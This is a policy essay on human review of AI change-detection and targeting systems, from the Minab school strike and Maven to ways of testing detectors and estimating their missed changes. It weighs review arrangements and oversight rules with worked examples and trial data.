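The new feature also creates a queue of alerts for staff to review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have a seriously outdated record, and that the feature flags 8 of those 10 and 5% of the rest. Staff would receive about 58 warnings, of which 8 would be correct, and two dangerous records would not be flagged. Staff who expect Maven to find every outdated record would again have no reason to check those two.

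Automated checks against public sources may still help. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare records with sites such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. In June, the Pentagon introduced a similar effort using AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Public maps also have errors and gaps, so the absence of a school from a map is weak evidence that a building is a legitimate target.

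### The unpublished Pentagon report

Cooper ordered the investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, according to Bloomberg's June article. A separate review of the intelligence was behind schedule in July, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

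In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. That could matter legally, because a provision in the House's defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days from the investigation's completion to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee, and that period would not begin while the investigation was officially open. The Senate's draft is also meant to force disclosure, and negotiators were still working on a final text in October.

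The elections have passed without a known release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on an article in The Atlantic, still reported that the Pentagon had not explained the causes of the strike. Accounts of the 2019 remark, the expectations of Maven and the missing civilian harm review therefore still rest on unnamed sources. Those sources may have described the investigation accurately, but they may also have had reasons to stress some failures over others.

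In a published, non-binding report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence."

### An owner, a deadline and a link

When an analyst confirms a change, someone has to decide whether the official record is wrong, correct it, and find every list and plan that copied the old version. No public account identifies anyone who had that job for the 2019 remark. A safer system would open a correction task as soon as the analyst saved the remark. It would assign the task to an office with the authority to edit the record, such as the DIA desk responsible for Iranian naval sites, rather than to an individual, because analysts change jobs. Until that office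 decides, every system that displays the target should show a warning such as "possible school, under review".

The task also needs a deadline based on the possible harm. Review of a new road can wait for the next map update, but a possible school on a target list should be reviewed within days. If the deadline passes, the task should go to a more senior officer and the site should be barred from attack until someone has reviewed it. A 30-day deadline on the 2019 remark would have expired more than six years before the missiles were launched.

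Finally, each copy of a record needs to keep the identifier of the original. Planners copy site records into target lists and attack plans, and a correction in MIDB does not update the copies they have already made. With the identifier, software can find those copies and mark them as out of date.

Such a system would also receive mistaken corrections, and an adversary could paint playground markings beside a barracks to disguise it. A warning should therefore prompt a new review of the site without deleting the site from the records.

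Change detection can make the workload manageable. Suppose an agency has 5,000 target records and each takes four hours to review properly. Ten analysts would need about a year to review them all. If software found 300 sites with new walls, entrances or buildings, they could review those in three weeks. The other 4,700 would still need a slower routine review, because the software will miss some changes and a building can become a school without looking different from above.

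## Which decisions people should review

Anyone who uses change detection has to decide what people should check, and there are four main options. People can scan every image, with the software's alerts to help them. They can check every alert but nothing else. They can check only some alerts, such as a random sample or those with the lowest confidence scores. Or the output can go to its users unchecked.

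### Four arrangements compared

The million-tile example with the lenient threshold allows a rough comparison. Each day the software flags 19 of the 20 relevant changes and about 1,000 other tiles. Assume that an analyst confirms 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, and that each check takes as long as in the methane study, 26 minutes for a real alert and 10 for a false one.

If analysts check every alert, they confirm about 17 of the 19 real ones. The recall of the whole arrangement is then

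recall after review = detector's recall × share of real alerts confirmed = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Analysts can confirm only the changes that the detector flagged, and they may wrongly reject some of those, so checking alerts can lower recall but never raise it. The detector missed the twentieth change, so nobody opens its tile and it stays unreported. Checking does cut the false reports from 1,000 to 20, which raises precision from 1.9% to 46%.

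The other arrangements need a few more assumptions. If analysts also scan the tiles without alerts, suppose they spend five seconds on each, find the missed change half the time and report ten more false changes. Half is a generous estimate, given how often people miss rare targets. For the selective arrangement, suppose the software sorts its alerts by score. The top 12, of which 11 are real, are reported unchecked. Analysts check the next 104, which include 5 real changes. Nobody checks the remaining 903, which include 3 real changes.

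| Arrangement | Real changes reported, out of 20 | False reports | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scan everything, with alerts to help | 17.6 | 30 | 1,562 |
| People check every alert | 17.1 | 20 | 175 |
| People check the uncertain alerts | 15.5 | 3 | 19 |
| Nobody checks | 19 | 1,000 | 0 |

Scanning everything takes nearly 200 analysts and finds one extra change every two days, or about 2,800 hours of work per extra change. But a single base that covers 200 tiles takes 17 minutes to scan, so an agency can have people look at every image of the few places where a miss would be disastrous.

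The unreviewed output contains the most real changes, but the recipient gets about 54 alerts for each one. If she needs to know which alerts show real changes, someone on her staff has to check them, probably with less training and fewer images than an NGA analyst. In that case, the zero in the last column means only that the work has moved to another office.

Checking only the uncertain alerts takes about a tenth of the hours and finds 1.6 fewer real changes a day, provided the software's confidence scores are accurate. If the software were as overconfident as the Air Force program that was 90% confident and right 25% of the time, about 9 of the 12 highest-scoring alerts would be false, and all 12 would go out unchecked.

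By checking a random sample of alerts over several weeks, the agency could estimate what share of its alerts are correct and whether that share is falling. However, checking 50 of the 1,019 alerts would turn up only about one real change and leave the other 969 alerts unchecked.

### What a second reader adds

Hospitals in many European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, and an intelligence agency could do the same with alerts. The benefit depends on what happens when the readers disagree. The table assumes that each reader confirms 90% of real alerts and 2% of false ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

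| Rule | Real changes confirmed, out of 19 flagged | False alerts confirmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 17.1 | 20 |
| Two readers, either can confirm | 18.8 | 40 |
| Two readers, both must confirm | 15.4 | 0.4 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 18.5 | 1.2 |

Letting either reader confirm an alert suits a warning system, while requiring both to confirm it suits a target list. Having a third reader settle disagreements improves on a single reader in both columns, and the roughly 43 disagreements a day would take her only some eight hours. The second reader adds far more work, because she doubles the 175 hours of checking.

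However, the two readers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same box around the same dark shape, the same low score and the same poor baseline image. If the second reader can also see the first reader's verdict, she has another reason to agree with it.

Suppose that 5% of the real alerts look false to every reader for reasons like these, and that each reader's other mistakes are independent. Each reader still confirms 90% of the real alerts. If one reader's confirmation is enough, two readers together confirm 94.7% instead of 99%, or 18.0 changes instead of 18.8. These shared mistakes cut the benefit of the second reader roughly in half.

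An agency can reduce the overlap by hiding the score and the first verdict from the second reader, or by giving the second reader an image from another sensor. These steps don't help catch changes that the software never flagged, because both readers review the same queue of alerts.

### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

NGA already sends out some products that nobody has checked. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth described a template, adopted by 2025, that labels these products "machine-generated GEOINT". He said nobody takes part in making or distributing them. He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so they could judge the risk and ask further questions.

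The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed a person's interpretation. Software fills in the matrix from the details of each product. NGA would not release the template or its full wording, so it is unclear whether the label also includes an error rate. Without one, a commander would know that nobody has checked the product but not how often such products are wrong.

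The label is still better than a false impression that someone checked. Its main limitation is that it can only appear on a product, so a commander who receives no product about a gravel lot isn't told that only software examined it. NGA could inform commanders by also publishing a map of the areas that software had searched and people had not.

Whitworth did not want every product to go out this way. He said that a person may need to double-check the model for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Under this approach, the level of review depends on how the product will be used.

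### The case for machines first

Pierson makes the strongest case for having software scan images first. She wants this to be the default, so people would have to justify each manual scan. They would still interpret what the software found and be responsible for the conclusions. The volume of images supports her case, because some would otherwise go unopened, and even a mediocre detector is better than that.

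She also argues that agencies hold software to a higher standard than people. They expect it to be accurate, explainable and hard to deceive, but nobody publishes the miss rate of an experienced analyst. Analysts are personally responsible for their judgements and have little doctrine on how to use a machine's confidence score, so checking everything by hand is the safe choice for their careers. She expects this to continue until the rules on accountability change.

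"Machines see first, humans decide" also leaves a decision to the machine. People never review the tiles that the software leaves out of the queue, and nobody is accountable for that choice. Pierson's division of labour works if the agency knows what the software misses, but she gives no recall figure for any military system to support her claim that the technology is mature.

Her comparison with radiology is also incomplete. She describes software that makes a first pass over medical images while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. But in many hospitals a doctor still looks at the whole image afterwards and can notice a tumour the software missed. An analyst who receives only alerts has no chance to see the changes the software missed.

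Returning to manual scanning would leave most images unopened, so these objections don't justify it. But they do mean an agency has to spend some of the time the software saves on finding out what it missed. Pierson would probably agree, since she wants permanent facilities to test models across sensors and conditions, though her first priority is getting systems into use.

### When approval becomes a formality

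Critics of human review doubt that the reviewer really decides anything. Ben Green, an American technology policy researcher, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty software look safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the reviewer.

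The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, accepts that military decision-support systems can gather information faster than people and may help commanders protect civilians. But it warns that speed and over-reliance on the systems' output can erode human judgement, and it wants the systems to support people's decisions without replacing them.

An officer who must approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 and must either approve the rest unchecked or leave them. If she approves them, the recipients get almost the same list as they would have without any review, but with her name on it. That is worse than NGA's labelled output, because the recipients now believe that a person has checked each item.

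A defender of review can answer that a commander can lengthen the 29 seconds by adding reviewers, accepting fewer targets, or capping the number of approvals per shift and marking everything else as unreviewed. Green's evidence also comes largely from civilian government, where an official often judges the same case as the software with no better information. An analyst who can request a new image or consult other intelligence can add information that the software didn't have.

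Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, not to remove people and let the software run. He also wants them to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit the justification and the evidence to public review. Secrecy rules out full public review of a military system, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could see the evidence.

Some of that evidence would be easy to collect. With the strict threshold, 86% of alerts are false, so an analyst who rejects only 10% of alerts is accepting most of the false ones. An agency could spot this in its logs within days. But a rejection rate of 86% wouldn't show that the analyst is filtering well, because they could be rejecting the wrong alerts.

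### What experiments and a screening trial found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content, such as text.

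The average includes cases where people were better than the AI on their own, and in those the combination tended to beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. An agency therefore needs to know whether analysts or the AI are better at judging an alert before it decides whether analysts should make the final decision. The answer may be different for missile sites in clear images than for trucks in snow.

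Few of these experiments gave the person and the machine separate jobs, such as having software search a million tiles and an analyst check what it finds. The negative average is therefore only weak evidence against having analysts check alerts. It is stronger evidence against showing them an AI's verdict on a question they could answer just as well without it.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, examined which cases to give to people. Participants judged whether statements were true, with predictions from an AI. They gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction in the cases they were given added almost nothing. This supports having people check only the uncertain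 alerts, but a snowstorm can make every confident score wrong at once, and fact-checking has no equivalent problem.

The most relevant trial of a working system comes from breast cancer screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, randomly assigned half of them to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists. For the other half, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the software's assessment. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

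| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the AI arrangement, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The small difference in cancers that appeared later could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was only to show that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse on that measure, and it did. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from sending risky cases to a second reader and how much came from showing radiologists what the software had found.

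MASAI and the pooled experiments seem to contradict each other because they made different comparisons. The trial compared people with AI to people without it, and the pooled experiments also found a clear gain in that comparison. We can't tell from the trial or its final results how the software would have done alone.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, which is the most important detail for imagery analysts. The trial therefore supports saving the second reader for suspicious cases, but not leaving images unread, as happens when analysts see only a queue of alerts. Cancer was also about 400 times as common in the trial as relevant changes are in the million-tile example. The researchers could count missed cancers because the women eventually fell ill, whereas analysts get no such record of missed trucks that leave before the next image.

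### Early Maven in Somalia

Military evidence is much thinner. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. The analysis, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, found no evidence that Maven had reduced that harm. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version published in The Intercept. The last row divides the minimum number of deaths by the number of strikes.

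| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

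Maven may have contributed to both, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But the Trump administration had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" earlier in 2017, and strikes had already surged that spring. The administration loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't separate the causes.

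The counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page with totals for the whole campaign, put civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while US forces had confirmed five. If US forces have not confirmed a death, Airwars includes it only when at least two credible sources report it and US forces were probably active nearby.

The Somali figures therefore can't show that Maven caused deaths, but they weigh against the claim that AI made strikes more careful. If Maven had a large protective effect, the looser rules more than cancelled it. The figures reveal little about human review, because people approved strikes in both periods. The rules changed how sure those people had to be, and that may matter more than whether a person is involved at all.

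During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that a survivor called Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

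If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A person then had to decide who was in it, which the detection could not show, and the raid left him little time to do so. He judged wrongly, so the software's better recall made the outcome worse.

### A false alarm in 1983

People who argue for human review usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds.

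Petrov had minutes to decide and still questioned the alert, so time pressure does not always make people accept an alert without scrutiny. He later said he had reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar had detected nothing. Because all three reasons came from outside the alert, a second officer who saw only the same screen would have had much less reason to doubt it.

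We can't tell from one case how often people catch such errors. People remember Petrov because he was right and the stakes were enormous, but nobody keeps a comparable list of officers who reported false alarms that someone else caught, or who dismissed real ones. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. A sensible military would not want its safety to depend on which officer was on duty.

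### Matching review to the next step

Whether review is worthwhile depends on what people or machines will do with the alert. Analysts who check every alert in the million-tile example remove 980 false ones a day and lose 1.9 real ones. Review pays when

980 × harm from acting on a false alert > 1.9 × harm from missing a real change + cost of the analysts' time

Leaving aside the analysts' time, review does more good than harm unless missing a real change is over 500 times as bad as acting on a false alert. If the next step is to photograph the gravel lot again, a false alert wastes one image, and missing a mobilisation could easily be over 500 times as bad. The alert should then go straight to the satellite without review, if there is capacity for 1,000 extra images. If the next step is a missile strike, acting on a false alert can kill people who had nothing to do with the war, so the case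 for review is stronger.

The table applies this reasoning to five possible steps. The levels of review are a judgement, and no study has tested them together.

| Next step | Harm if the alert is false | Review before the step |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the place again | A wasted image | None, if satellites have capacity |
| Mark a target as a possible school and suspend attacks on it | A delay in attacking a valid target | None, but people must review it before lifting the suspension |
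| Update a map | A wrong road until someone corrects it | The uncertain cases and a random sample |
| Warn a commander of a possible attack | Forces go on alert for nothing | None for a labelled first alert, then an analyst's verdict as soon as possible |
| Add a place to a target list | Deaths | Two readers with separate evidence |

Whether a software decision needs human approval can depend on whether it suspends an attack or adds a target. People can usually undo the harm from a wrongly suspended attack, but they may not get the chance if the software wrongly adds a target. Requiring approval for both would delay suspensions, the kind of correction that might have saved the school at Minab.

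Warning is the hardest case, because both delay and error are dangerous. If an analyst takes 26 minutes to confirm an alert, the commander has 26 fewer minutes to react. Sending the raw alert immediately, with a label like NGA's, avoids this delay. But a commander who receives 54 alerts for every real change will soon stop reading them, so only the highest-scoring alerts should be sent without review.

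Human-on-the-loop oversight suits steps that are slow or reversible. If software books a satellite pass for two hours from now, a supervisor has time to notice and cancel it. If it starts an action that finishes in ten seconds, she won't have time to stop it, even though she has the authority.

The use of an alert can also change after the review. An analyst might check an alert about a new wall quickly because it will only update a map, and a year later a planner might use that map to choose targets. The record should therefore show how the analyst checked the alert and for what purpose, and software should block a more dangerous use until someone has checked it more thoroughly.

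The Pentagon already ties review to consequences in software development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, its guidance in effect since September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. Targeting doctrine may be moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the version approved in April 2026 looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

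A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. Approving a strike surely counts, but leaving an image tile out of the queue or failing to question an old record probably doesn't, although either can determine what the person approving the strike sees.

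### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often cite it as a rule that a human must be "in the loop," a phrase it does not use.

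The 2023 version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. A program that compares satellite images and sends alerts to analysts is not a weapon system, so the directive sets no level of review for it, even if the alerts later influence a strike.

The directive would cover the same change detection program if it were built into a weapon, such as an armed drone, but not if it ran at NGA. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets or point them out to an operator. Software such as the Maven Smart System lies between these cases because it can recommend targets and weapons but does not fire the weapons itself. On a plain reading, the directive governs the weapon and not the software that recommended the target.

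The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems may already have changed. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The order also called for separate policies on AI in national security systems generally, which could cover an imagery program that the weapons directive leaves out.

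Other rules make a similar distinction between weapons and systems that only sense or identify targets. A September 2026 memo on drone defences gives reviewers ten days to complete a weapon's legal review once they have the information they need, and exempts non-weapons such as passive sensors from extensive legal review, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Countries at the United Nations were deciding in November whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The working definition there covers only a single system that both selects and strikes a target. Bot Mutiny notes that target identification systems such as Maven would fall outside it.

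Commanders who use the output of monitoring software must still follow the laws of war, which require them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But that duty applies to the commander at the moment of attack. It doesn't limit how many alerts an agency may have one analyst approve in an hour, or specify who must look at the images that produced no alert.

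## Testing detectors and counting what they miss

With the strict threshold, the software in the million-tile example misses four of the day's 20 relevant changes. Those four tiles are among the 999,884 that raised no alert. Analysts could try to estimate how many changes were missed by opening a random sample of the unflagged tiles. But if they checked 3,000, which takes about four hours at five seconds each, and found no missed change, that would put hardly any limit on how many the software missed.

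If a share m of the unflagged tiles contains a missed change, analysts who check n random tiles will find none with a probability of (1 − m)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when m reaches about

m = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 checks that find no missed changes. That would mean about 1,000 missed changes in a million tiles. The software flagged 16 real changes that day, so its recall could be anywhere from less than 2% to 100%.

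A detector that flagged nothing would usually pass this check, because all 20 changes would be among the unflagged tiles and a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them 94% of the time. To show that the software misses no more than four changes in a million tiles, analysts would have to open 750,000 unflagged tiles and find no changes, which takes more than 1,000 hours. The rule also holds only if analysts recognise every missed change they open. If they recognise only half, the limit from the 3,000-tile sample doubles to 2,000 missed changes.

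Over a year, 3,000 checks a day would find about four missed changes, enough to estimate recall at between 63% and 94%. By then, though, the agency would probably have replaced the model.

### Seeded changes

Random checks fail because real misses are so rare. An agency can get around this by planting, or seeding, changes whose location it knows and counting how many the software flags. Suppose it seeds 300 changes over a month and the software, set to the lenient threshold, flags 285. The estimated recall is 95%, with a margin of error of

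1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points either way.

The agency can paste trucks from one image into another, reuse old image pairs in which people have confirmed a real change, or park its own trucks on a training ground for satellites to photograph. Pasted trucks are the cheapest, but they may have sharper edges than real ones, or shadows that point the wrong way. Real trucks avoid these faults, but few agencies could park 300 of them at 300 different sites, and none could park them on an adversary's base.

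Recall measured on seeded changes applies to real changes only if the real ones are as hard to find. Suppose 40% of real changes are under camouflage netting, and the software finds 45% of those and 95% of the rest. Its recall on real changes is then 75%, but a test that seeds only trucks in the open will give 95%.

An average can also hide a weakness that is present in the test results. Suppose 30 of the 300 seeded changes were in snow, and the software found 21 of those and 264 of the other 270. Recall is 95% overall, but about 98% without snow and 70% with it. With only 30 cases, the snow figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so an agency that worries about snow should seed changes in snow more often than snow actually occurs.

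Testers also have to choose the processing stage at which they add the seeded change. If they paste trucks into an image that software has already aligned and masked for cloud, they test the neural network but not the alignment or masking. They should therefore paste the trucks into a copy of the raw image. The next comparison must use the clean original as its baseline, or the system will falsely report that the trucks have left.

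Seeded changes can also test the people who handle the alerts. If the software flagged 285 of 300 seeded changes, a recall of 95%, analysts might open 240 of those alerts and confirm 210. Only 70% of the seeded changes would then reach a report. To test whether reports lead to corrections in the target database, the agency could seed a new wall and school entrance at a site listed in a copy of the database and see whether anyone corrects the copy. At Minab, a test like this could have revealed that remarks in the imagery tool did not reach the official record.

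### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Software called threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener marks it, she sees a message that it was a test, and if she lets the bag through, she sees a message about what she missed. Supervisors get a record of how many inserted threats each screener finds during ordinary work, when she doesn't know which bags are tests.

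Airport screeners who see the same test images repeatedly learn to recognise them, so the library needs regular additions. One shift also includes too few test images to judge a screener's performance. If she finds 85 of 100, her measured detection rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and she may need months to see 100.

The comparison with satellite imagery is incomplete because a screener sees every bag, while an imagery analyst sees only what the software flags. An agency that put test images directly into the alert queue would measure the performance of its analysts but not of the detector.

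Seeding has drawbacks too. At 26 minutes for each confirmed change, ten seeded changes a day would take about four hours of analysts' time. Seeding also makes real-looking targets more common in the queue, so analysts may find a larger share of them than they would on an ordinary day. Each seeded change also needs a hidden tag that makes the software remove it as soon as the analyst has judged it, because a seeded column of trucks must never reach a commander as a warning.

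### Audits weighted towards important sites

An agency can also look for real misses where they are most likely or would do the most harm. In the earlier example, half of the day's relevant changes occur in 1,000 tiles around known bases. If the strict threshold misses one change in five everywhere, two of its four misses are in those tiles and two are in the other 999,000. The table compares two ways to allocate 3,000 checks, assuming that analysts recognise every change they see.

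| Checks | Missed changes in that area | Misses found a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random tiles from the whole area | 4 | 0.012 |
| All 1,000 tiles around the bases | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 random tiles from everywhere else | 2 | 0.004 |

The weighted audit finds about 170 times as many misses for the same effort. To estimate the total, each find has to count for all the similar tiles that nobody checked:

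estimated misses = sum, over the misses found, of 1 / (chance that analysts checked that tile)

Analysts check every tile near the bases and one in 500 elsewhere, so when they estimate the total number of misses, each miss found near a base counts as one and each miss found elsewhere counts as about 500. After ten days they will probably have found 20 misses near the bases and none elsewhere, which gives an estimate of 20 when the true total is 40. A single find elsewhere would raise the estimate to about 520. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of misses near the bases but very little information about misses elsewhere.

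Change scores also help locate misses. Each day, the 903 tiles that score between the strict and the lenient thresholds contain three of the four missed changes. If analysts open a random 90 of these tiles a day, they should find about nine misses in a month. They check about a tenth of the tiles, so each miss they find counts as ten. The estimate is therefore 90 misses a month, or three a day, though chance alone could put the daily estimate anywhere from 1.4 to 5.7. At a minute per tile, the check takes an hour and a half a day.

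The method relies on the agency's idea of where to look. The fourth miss scored too low to fall between the thresholds, perhaps because the trucks were under netting, so an audit of near misses will never include it. A list of important sites won't include the wood forty kilometres away where the second column of trucks is. Every tile therefore needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out any misses in the tiles that can't be selected.

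The agency can also mix the audit tiles with flagged ones and hide the scores, so that analysts don't assume there is nothing to find.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture–recapture is a method from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

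Two change detectors can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one finds 16 real changes, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The first detector found 12 of the second one's 15, so its recall is about 80%. If its 16 changes are 80% of the total, there were 20:

total = 16 × 15 / 12 = 20

Together the detectors found 19 different changes, so the estimate implies that there was one more that neither found. The usual margin of error for these numbers is about two changes either way, although the total can't be below 19.

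This assumes that a change one detector misses is no harder than any other for the second detector to find. Two networks trained on the same images violate this assumption because they tend to miss the same changes. Suppose there were 30 changes, ten of them hidden from both detectors by netting. The counts would still be 16, 15 and 12, and the estimate would still be 20. The first detector would appear to have a recall of 80% when it had found only 53% of the changes. The margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem, since it accounts for chance but not for changes that neither detector can find.

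Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same changes. An agency could compare an optical detector with a radar detector, or software with an analyst who scans the same area without seeing the alerts. Reports from people on the ground would be even better, though they tend to cover places that were already of interest. If the two sources have opposite strengths, for example because one works in cloud and the other only in clear weather, they detect fewer of the same changes and the estimate of missed changes comes out too high.

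Mistakes in the counts also affect the estimate. Analysts must first reject the false alerts, then recognise when two detections show the same change. If they fail to match two of the 12 pairs, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises from 20 to 24.

### Monitoring a system in use

A test result describes how the detector performed on the day of the test. Afterwards, the agency can track the number of alerts and their precision for each region, sensor and season. A sudden rise in alerts often means something has gone wrong with the images. A fall is harder to interpret. The figures for a snowy week are an example, and they assume that snow halves both the recall and the false alarm rate.

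| | Normal week | Snowy week |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 116 | 58 |
| Real changes among them | 16 | 8 |
| Precision | 14% | 14% |
| Seeded changes found | 80% | 40% |

A manager who watched only precision would see no problem, and the drop in alerts could mean a quiet week. Only the seeded changes show that the detector now misses half of what it used to find. The agency should therefore keep seeding changes every season instead of testing once before delivery.

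The system also needs to record the days for which it has no clear image. Suppose that in a 30-day month, satellites took clear images of the gravel lot on 12 days, cloudy ones on ten, and none on the other eight. "No change detected" then covers only those 12 days, but users are likely to assume it covers more. Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, said in May 2026 that some people believe the agency can already watch everything all the time, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. "I wish that were true," he said. Displaying the date of the last clear image beside each site would help correct that belief.

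Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results. A named officer should have the authority to return a site to manual scanning under a rule the agency sets in advance, for example when the detector finds fewer than 70% of seeded changes. If she has to argue for the switch during a snowstorm, the snow may melt before she gets approval. Scanning a base of 200 tiles takes about 17 minutes, so scanning 50 snowbound bases every day would take 14 hours, or nearly two analysts' working time.

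The agency has to keep those analysts and their skills. *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), a written statement to Congress, reports that automated change detection and similar tools do about 30% of NGA's basic analytic work. If all of them failed at once, people would have to do about 43% more basic work than they do now. Such a complete failure is unlikely, and Markham doesn't explain how NGA measured the 30%, but an agency that cuts staff as its software improves will find it harder to return to manual analysis.

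### Retesting after an update

An update can raise the overall detection rate and still make the system worse at detecting an important kind of change. Suppose the old model found 285 of 300 seeded changes and the new one finds 288. The new model might have found 12 changes that the old one missed but failed to find nine that the old one caught. If all nine are vehicles in snow, an agency watching a northern border should keep the old model there until developers have fixed the new one. To notice the problem, the agency has to run both models on the same images and have someone look at each disagreement.

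Change scores may shift when the model is updated. A threshold of 0.9 that gave 100 false alerts a day with the old model might give 10 or 1,000 with the new one. The operator has to set the threshold again after every update, even when the new model ranks tiles better.

Test images become a less reliable measure with repeated use, because developers who see the results will adjust the model until it does well on those images. The agency should keep some images secret, as IARPA did with eight of its regions, and add new ones as adversaries change their equipment.

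### NGA's accreditation of models

National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) director Frank Whitworth told reporters in August 2024 that the agency would start a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that it was meant to set a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are. The agency's *NGA launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024) explains that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures. A team could follow good procedures and still build a detector that misses many changes, although it should at least learn this from its own testing.

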